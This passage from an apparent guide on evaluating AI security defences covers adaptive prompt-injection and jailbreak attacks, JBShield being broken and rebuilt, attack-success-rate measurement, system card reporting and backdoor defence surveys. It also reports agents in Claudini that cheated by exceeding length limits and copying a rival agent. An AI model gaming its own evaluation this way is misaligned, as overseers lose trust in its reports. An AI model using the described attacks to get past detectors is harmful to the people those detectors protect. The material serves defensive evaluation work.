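| Sandwich prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
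| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The 1% for Spotlighting is similarly misleading because Spotlighting was run on top of Meta SecAlign, which let through only 5% of the fixed attacks on its own.

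The results also suggest that these defences sometimes help. Spotlighting made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini adaptive attacks succeeded 47% of the time with it, compared with 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would raise the rate again, which may well be right, but they didn't test it.

#### Why the figures don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences by their results, such as the attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 98% against RPO, because they mostly tested each defence on the benchmark that its designers had used. An attack on RPO succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer to its own user, an attack on PIGuard if an agent took an action that a third party had planted, and an attack on StruQ if the model printed a set phrase. The attacks differed too, and nobody knows how RPO would have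 done against the search that PIGuard faced.

Even the rows of the table aren't fully comparable. For Protect AI, the researchers left out some tasks that became impossible because the filter removed the information the attacker was trying to steal. The tests used only 80 combinations of task and attack, so a gap of five percentage points is a difference of four combinations. PIGuard had a lower figure, but it also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

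Nasr and colleagues didn't test isolation systems such as CaMeL, whose fixed plans would have guaranteed that the attack failed on most of the tasks. The failure of all twelve defences they did test therefore isn't evidence that CaMeL would have failed.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges gave them an agent that had a task, and they had to make it take a specific action. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defence it had, if any. At least one person succeeded in each challenge.

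The search attack had also been tried on 29 of these scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them after up to 800 queries, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all 29. A company that had relied on the search alone would have wrongly concluded that the defence held in about nine of them.

This comparison favours the human contestants, because it sets one run of the search against everyone who tried the same scenario, which could be hundreds. A single person may not beat the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

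The contest is a poor guide to the strength of each defence. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. This is probably because different people, with different amounts of practice, tried the two versions, though Spotlighting may have helped the attackers.

Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers took a collection of prompt injections by human contestants, removed the human text and had the model write its own. Its injections had a substantially higher average success rate than the humans', although the researchers caution in a footnote that this doesn't make the model better in general.

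Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, suggest that human red teaming may be close to its limit, at least against Google's Gemini models. They report that fewer than 1% of attacks from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are transfer attacks, which people wrote for earlier models, so the result doesn't show how often the same people would succeed if they attacked the new models directly.

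### AI agents as testers

If AI agents could carry out adaptive tests, far more operators could afford them. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how close agents were to doing this. They gave agents the code of 75 defences for image classifiers, of which 51 came from research projects and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. They counted a defence as broken if an agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

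An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75%, but only nine of the 51 real defences, or 17%. (The paper's abstract gives 13%.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 real defences. The agents mostly got stuck on the code before they could test a defence's security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 running in the required form and found gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

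Those models are now old. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. An agent received a library of more than 30 published gradient-based methods, proposed a new one, tested it and studied the result. It repeated this cycle about 100 times without human help, a process called autoresearch.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. The best algorithm written by an agent got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best published method. The researchers then attacked Meta SecAlign with algorithms that the agents had developed on unrelated models, for the task of making a model produce random tokens. The best of these succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

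The agents had few new ideas. They mostly combined parts of existing methods and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse without the library. Some also cheated. After about 95 rounds, one started lengthening the attack text beyond the limit and trying random seeds until one scored well, which improved its score in training but not on new requests. Another copied from a rival agent running on the same computers. Someone still has to check the results by hand.

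*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive this kind of attack. That is reasonable for a model whose parameters attackers can get, such as the published version of Magika. The test matters less for a shop that rents its model, because the attack algorithms need white-box access. The shop couldn't run the test without that access.

Kurakin and colleagues' swarm needs only queries. It has eight teams of two agents, and each agent may test 20 texts, for a total of 320. The agents share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. In each of 100 invented scenarios, they try to make a model call a tool that has nothing to do with the user's request.

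Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attackers ran on any of three weaker Gemini models and had 150 queries. When the attackers ran on Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios if they had 150 queries and in 66 if they had the full 320. Attackers also succeeded much more often when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Argon attackers with 150 queries, the older Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of the time when the attackers began without a library of strategies, but only 5% when they added each successful strategy to a library as they went.

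These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate defences against prompt injection, and most of the planted actions were harmless, so there was less to alert a model to the attack. They also ran a smaller test with harmful goals, a different attacker model and Google's defences switched on. A version of their attack succeeded in six of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while the only earlier adaptive attack they could reproduce succeeded in two.

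### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. It separately scores how much the prompt resembles a harmful request and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for an attack they had adapted to it, but they didn't describe that attack in detail or release its code.

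In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield again on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with full knowledge of the detector. They first used a gradient-based attack that targeted only the model's tendency to refuse. It weakened the refusals, but JBShield caught nearly everything, and at most 6% of the attacks succeeded. They then targeted only the detector. At most half of these attacks succeeded, and many of the rest got past JBShield without making the model say anything harmful.

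An attack aimed at both of JBShield's scores, for harm and for jailbreaking, succeeded on 53.4% of the 88 prompts for which it produced a candidate, or about 47 of the 100 prompts tried. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time, but lowering the harm score was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Adjusting the detector with more or fewer examples didn't help, and in one case the attack's success rate rose to 64.1%. JBShield can also alter the activations of suspicious prompts to make the model refuse, but up to 38% of the attacks still worked with this feature on.

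Derya and Sunar then built a replacement. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. It compares these 15 measurements with those for ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that resembles neither. It doesn't need to flag openly harmful prompts because the model should refuse them. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield.

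They also attacked the replacement, again with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. They attribute this to a conflict between two things the attacker has to do at once, weaken the signs of refusal and imitate a harmless prompt.

That is a much better test than most new defences get, but there are several reasons not to rely on the 7%. The designers of the defence also designed the attack, and they tested it on only one model. Most runs reached the 600-step limit without success, so longer runs might have done better, although most of the attacks that worked did so early. The lowest weight they tried for evading the detector worked best, so a lower one might work better still. As printed, the attack's formula rewards moving away from the harmless profile, which is the opposite of what they intended. This may be a misprint,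 but they hadn't yet released the code needed to check.

An attacker could also avoid the problem by using a different family of attack. When another language model writes the jailbreak in fluent prose, the new detector catches only 58% of attempts, while JBShield catches 77%. The model would refuse some of the attempts that the new detector misses, but nobody has adapted this kind of attack to that detector. A tester deciding whether to deploy it should start by doing so.

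### Whether an attacker with unlimited resources is realistic

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which most attackers don't have. The phishers Apruzzese and colleagues studied mostly blurred or cropped logos. The shop's owner could reasonably object that a filter may be good enough for a shop even if researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can beat it.

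Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break, and that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker. They accept that some good defences, such as encryption, rely on attacks needing a lot of computation. But breaking encryption would take more computing power than anyone has, so a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented processors does not offer comparable protection.

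This is a good answer for a defence that has to prevent a disaster on its own. It is less convincing for the shop, because a day on a cluster probably costs more than the refund. The filter is good enough for the shop if every attack costs more than it earns. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The objection would be stronger if the attacks had needed huge resources, but most didn't. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. The highest median for any defence and model was 110. One person could send 46 emails in an afternoon, although the figures leave out failed searches, and the attacker had better feedback than a customer gets, including the filters' confidence scores.

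Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only how often an attack works. A language model has six rounds to improve the attack text, and tests it on several user requests in each round. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%.

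Systems that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks better. DRIFT, which limits an agent to a plan based on the user's request, went from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, although it usually reduced utility the most.

The filters did worst when the text determined what the agent should do, for example when the user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54% of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17% when the user had spelled out what to do. The shop agent's task is closer to the to-do list example, because the customer's email largely determines what the agent should do next.

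So the objection justifies testing with more than one budget, but not going back to fixed attacks. The shop could test its agent with the three emails per order that it plans to allow, and again with several hundred, to see how much the defence depends on the limit.

### What a failed attack shows

One verified success refutes a claim that an attack can't succeed, but a failed attack shows only that a particular tester didn't succeed with a particular method and budget. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

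A failed attack should do little to reassure an operator if it also fails on the undefended system, or if the agent running it couldn't get the code to work. It is stronger evidence for the defence if the same attack easily beats the undefended system, more queries no longer help, and both people and programs have tried. The evidence is strongest when there is also a reason the attack can't work, as with CaMeL's fixed plans, although that reason may not rule out other attacks.

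A good result can also go out of date even if the defence doesn't change. A tester whose best attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. With Argon as the attacker and the full number of queries, attacks in the same test succeeded 34 times out of 100. An operator should therefore record which model carried out the attack and repeat the test when a stronger one becomes available, because attackers will be able to use it too.

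## Making attack success rates comparable

The 34 successes in 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote, how many queries the attackers had and what counted as a success. Every attack success rate depends on choices like these, so an operator has to find out what each rate measures before comparing two of them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take their answer from statistics and the social sciences. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an unknown quantity, much as a poll estimates how a country would vote. Three things define that quantity:

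- The goal distribution is what attackers want, and how often they want each thing. For the shop, it is the mix of undeserved refunds that people try to get.
- The success criterion is the exact rule for what counts as success. "The shop paid a refund on an order outside its returns policy" is a usable rule, but "the agent behaved unsafely" is not.
- The attack conditions are what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, including the number of attempts.

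A test can only approximate the goal distribution and the success criterion. It uses a list of sample goals for the first and a judge for the second.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of the intended quantity. A trial would fail this requirement if one hospital recorded deaths less carefully than the other.

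Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee that their attack success rates are comparable. If a filter's designers trained it on the attacks in a public test set, it will do well on that set even if it misses other attacks. The tests also don't always have to be identical, since a French version of the refund agent needs to be tested with French emails.

None of this matters to a tester who only wants to find flaws, because a single wrongful refund is enough for that.

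### One attempt or 392

Researchers who make several attempts at each goal, such as getting an answer to one forbidden request, may count the goal as met if any attempt worked, or may score only one of the attempts.

Huang and colleagues used both methods in a single comparison in 2023. Their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, doesn't change the request but varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings on Llama 2 13B Chat and generated eight answers with each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer. They compared this with GCG, a gradient-based attack that searches for text to add to the request. They ran GCG for 500 steps and then generated one answer. Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%, and they concluded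 that their attack was more effective.

Suppose that every answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

An attack that fails 99 times in 100 would therefore have a success rate of about 98% by the first counting method and 1% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to choose the answer lowered the rate only modestly. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate texts it produced. GCG might still do worse, but we can't tell from the published figures.

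They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, generating 49 answers for each request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it moved others from almost no chance to a small one. With 49 attempts, even a 2% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

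Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most scored below 60%. Their baseline, sending each plain request once, succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a very random setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat a plain request repeated equally often.

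Allowing more attempts per goal makes an attack look better but a defence look worse, so a filter tested with one attempt per goal will look better than an equally good filter tested with 50.

A reader cannot convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate over many attempts. Two refund agents could each pay out on 1% of fraudulent emails. The first has a 1% chance of paying on each email, whatever the order. The second always pays on one order in 100, perhaps because of an odd product code, and never pays on the rest. After 392 emails about each order, the first agent has paid on about 98% of the orders and the second still on 1%. A tester therefore has to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts.

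The same label can mean different things in different papers. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a goal that any one of several attacks achieves, while Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. *PISmith* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for prompt injection, uses clearer labels, with ASR@1 for success within one attempt and ASR@10 for success within ten. However, its main comparison on agent tasks gives ASR@1 for every attacker but ASR@10 only for those trained by reinforcement learning, so only ASR@1 can be used to compare them all.

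### When the judge or the test set is wrong

Even with the same number of attempts, a success rate is misleading if the test counts the wrong things. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of AI companies. Plain requests succeeded 80–94% of the time in some categories, but these rates may overstate how unsafe the models were, because some of the requests were not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. The shop would make the same mistake if its test included orders that really did qualify for a refund.

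The judge can also make mistakes, and they needn't be equally common for every system. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. This FPR belongs to the judge and has nothing to do with how many honest emails a filter blocks. On average, the measured rate is

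expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. With 100 attacks on each system, the judge's verdicts must look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 of 50 (TPR 0.76) | 45 of 50 (TPR 0.90) |
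| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 of 50 (FPR 0.16) | 15 of 50 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |

Knowing only a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make attack success rates comparable. If the true success rate α is one half, an accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR = 0.6, and by the formula the measured rate is the average of the TPR and FPR. The TPR is therefore the measured rate plus 0.3, and the FPR is the measured rate minus 0.3. Both must lie between 0 and 1, so a judge with 80% accuracy could have given any rate from 30% to 70% for the same system.

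A tester who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by turning the formula around:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.5. The tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on that system's answers.

The judge's errors matter most when a defence is good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks on a defended agent succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It will count nine of the successes and about 50 of the failures as successes, so the measured rate will be 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. A defence that allowed half as many successful attacks would still measure 5.4%. Checking every reported success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for the twelve defences, removes the false positives. It doesn't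 find the success that the judge missed, so the tester should also check some of the reported failures.

Evidence suggests that judges treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Chouldechova and colleagues cite, ran a jailbreak on two older Claude models and scored the results with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge that ran on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe response by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

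The type of attack can also affect how a judge scores answers. Attacks that add nonsense strings may confuse the model into inventing an answer that looks harmful but is useless, and some judges count such answers as successes. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, possibly because judges make different errors on long texts. If so, a defence that made a model's answers longer could lower the measured success rate without stopping any attacks.

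The shop can measure attack success more easily than jailbreak researchers can, because its payment records show whether a refund went out. A person may still have to decide whether the order qualified, but the shop doesn't need a model to judge whether an answer is "harmful".

### What no successes in 100 attacks can show

Suppose that the shop's tester sends 100 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

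(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The tester can therefore rule out rates above about 3%, in the sense that a higher rate would produce such a clean result less than one time in 20. But a rate of 3% isn't reassuring if attackers can keep trying, because there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 attacks succeeds.

For larger tests, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A thousand failed attacks give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. The same calculation applies to false positives. If a filter passes 1,000 harmless inputs without blocking any, its false positive rate could still be 0.3%. At the mail provider, that rate would block about 300 million harmless files a week.

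The bound also holds only for attacks like those in the test. Attackers running on weaker models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, which gives a bound of 3%. That bound doesn't cover attackers running on Argon itself, which succeeded in 13 of the scenarios with the same number of queries.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

The calculation assumes the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. This is often false. If a tester takes five techniques and writes 20 versions of each, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the 100 attacks count as only five independent trials. With no successes in five trials, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Wording usually matters somewhat, so most test sets probably fall between this case and full independence.

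In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in collections of attacks that developers could use to train a defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 agent tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

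The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and tested both with three kinds of attack not used in training. The most effective of the three succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. Across the two models and two training methods that He and colleagues tested, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings.

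Their explanation is that an automated attacker is rewarded for success, so once it finds a technique that works, it keeps using it. One such technique is to claim that the user's task is already finished. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could satisfy this feature by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

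To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program then looked for a small set of recurring techniques that could be combined to reproduce the explanations. Another language model graded how completely those techniques explained attacks from a different source, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2. The score for PISmith's collection stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds and sometimes fell, even though the collection kept growing. When the researchers rewarded their own attacker for finding new techniques, its score reached about 0.6.

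The link between variety and a better defence is less certain. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three settings, the two collections differed by only one or two tasks. The variety score also depends on a language model's grades and on a single outside source of attacks. Still, the finding that the attackers repeated themselves doesn't depend on the 40 tasks, and it is a good reason to distrust a vendor who says a product withstood thousands of attacks. The vendor should also say how many techniques those attacks covered and give the success rate for each.

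### What a survey of backdoor defences found

Researchers who defend against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through training data, have had similar trouble comparing results. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how 183 papers, published at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, tested their backdoor defences.

About 73% of the papers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet. The most common attacks in the tests were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

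Many defences also need resources that an operator may not have. Some need extra models, which the operator may have to train from scratch. Others need examples of poisoned data, or clean examples from the original training set. Someone who downloads a finished model from a public site often has none of these. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences with five attacks, four model designs and three image collections. The results varied greatly between collections. With a defence called PDB, the model kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST and fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded, but the defence failed entirely on ImageNet. Metasift stopped almost every attack on ImageNet and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, but average accuracy was below 13% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

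The attack success rate could also be low because a defence had left the model unable to recognise almost anything, including the attacker's trigger. On CIFAR-100, when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data, the average attack success rate with the defence AIBD was 0%, but the model's accuracy was only 3.5%. With another defence, BadExpert, accuracy was 81% but 67% of the attacks succeeded. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported accuracy on clean data, fewer than reported the attack success rate.

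For more than half of the defences, attack success rates varied quite a lot across ten runs of the same experiment, so a single run could easily rank two defences in the wrong order. Abad and colleagues recommend repeating each test and reporting the spread as well as the average.

Their own results probably understate how well some defences can work, because they used each defence's default settings and didn't adjust them for new pictures. An operator with time to tune PDB or Metasift might get better results. But an operator who doesn't know what the attack looks like has little information to guide the tuning, and most of the papers gave no clear method for choosing the settings.

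One remedy is a shared platform on which everyone runs the same attacks. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built one for prompt injection because defences were hard to compare without a common platform. A platform can standardise the goals, the attacks and the number of attempts, but it can't ensure that the judge is equally accurate for every system, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardisation alone isn't enough.

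### How developers report prompt injection

A shop that rents a language model can't repeat its developer's tests, so it has to rely on the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for prompt injection in 2026, but in different forms. Both have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so these figures are better evidence of how the companies report than of current risk.

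Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

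These figures show why it is useful to measure success rates at several numbers of attempts. In about a fifth of the cases, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. Some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others, which nobody could have learned from the single-attempt rate.

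TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August update from OpenAI. Direct attacks on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks, which reach the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the shop if its agent fetches customers' emails with a tool. Both figures are averages over attempts across OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 11% with three emails and 85% with 50, but the Opus 4.6 figures suggest that such calculations can be badly wrong.

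| Model | Test | Result | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, no safeguards | 0% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 78.6% | Up to 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 57.1% | Up to 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.05% | Average over attempts |
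| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% | Average over attempts |

The attack success rates of 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 3.77% for Sol come from tests with different goals, attackers and tasks, so they don't establish that Sol is almost five times as safe. Even for one model, the type of task can matter a lot. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Sol's robustness score for prompt injection was 1.000 for attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, but 0.910 for attacks through function calls. The refund agent issues refunds through function calls, so an average of the two scores would make the agent look safer than it is.

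Summaries of system cards can omit how many attempts a success rate covers. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. For Opus 4.8, the rate was 2.09%. The 0.41% could be the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts did. If it is the share of attempts, and the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

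The same card has also led to different verdicts on whether the models had improved. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to earlier models in resisting attacks on agents, and reported the best result so far on an outside prompt injection test by the company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card placed this beneath a reassuring headline. These statements can all be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another, so an operator needs the result for the test that most resembles their own system.

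The safeguards also need to be named. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two products are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so a result for one needn't hold for the other. Noting the card's date also helps. OpenAI corrected some health benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and anyone who had copied the earlier values would have had no way to notice the change.

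### A reporting checklist

A report on a defence should contain at least these seven items. The examples are invented and describe a test of the refund agent with a filter.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The goals and how the testers chose them, the rule for success, and what the attacker knows and can access | Refunds on 300 orders that don't qualify, drawn at random from last year's refused claims. The attacker has read the agent's instructions and can see its replies. |
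| Attempts | The success rate after one attempt and after larger numbers, and how many techniques the attacks cover | Four orders refunded after one email and nine after three. The emails used 14 techniques. |
| Attack cost | Queries, working time and money, including preparation and failed runs | Two days' work and 6,000 practice emails to a copy of the agent |
| Judge error | The successes missed and the failures wrongly counted, separately for each system and type of attack | Payment records decided. A person checked every payout and 100 refusals, with and without the filter, and found no errors. |
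| False positives | The share of harmless inputs blocked, at the same threshold as in the attack test | 14 of 2,000 honest emails delayed |
| Utility | Performance on ordinary work with and without the defence | 91% of genuine requests settled correctly with the filter and 93% without |
| Raw logs | Every attempt, with its result, the judge's verdict, the settings and the versions of the software | A file with one line per email |

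Nine refunds on 300 orders is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Another filter that let through 12 refunds would not be clearly worse.

The entry for attempts should also explain what "adaptive" means. He et al. note that machine learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows about the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines the attack by trying it on the target. The attacker in the example is adaptive in both senses.

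Researchers are most likely to leave out the logs, which are also the hardest item to replace. With one line per email, anyone can work out the success rate after one email or after three, and compare it with another test that stopped at either number. If a later check finds that the judge made mistakes, they can correct the rate without repeating the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that papers defined their success rates ambiguously and that the published code left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. A log of successful attacks is also useful to attackers, so the shop might share the full text only with other testers and publish the results without it, which would still be enough to recalculate the rates.

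## Whether a test result carries over to another deployment

Even a complete report describes one system at one time. A reader who wants to use the same defence usually has a different system and has to judge how much of the result still applies. Researchers have measured how defences perform when applied to a different field, model or task, and when attackers and software change within the same deployment. The defences sometimes performed better after these changes, but more often worse.

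### From pictures to malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested whether DART, a form of adversarial training from image research, also protects a Windows malware detector called AdvDA. AdvDA is meant to cope with drift, the gradual change in malware that makes an older detector miss newer samples. Every month it retrains on a fixed set of older files and 500 labelled recent ones, then classifies the next month's files. The test repeated this cycle over five months of 2024 with nine configurations. One had no defence, six used DART, and two trained on programs that the MalGuise attack had altered.

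The image defence DART protected the AdvDA detector against the small PGD changes that DART uses in training, but not against MalGuise. AdvDA seems well suited to an image defence because it converts each program into a picture and uses a network first trained on photographs. One version of DART cut the success rate of PGD attacks from 100% to 3.2%. MalGuise, however, succeeded 10–15% of the time against the six DART versions, compared with 13% against the detector with no defence. Training on MalGuise's own output lowered its success rate to 5% with almost no loss in detection.

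The 13% for the undefended detector is surprisingly low, given that MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes. The researchers think that small local changes, the only kind MalGuise makes, tend to have little effect on AdvDA's network. That may be right, but the two detectors differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Anyone relying on the MalConv result would have greatly overestimated the danger MalGuise posed to AdvDA. The 100% for PGD may also overstate the danger, because PGD changes the picture directly and nobody checked that a working program could produce the altered picture.

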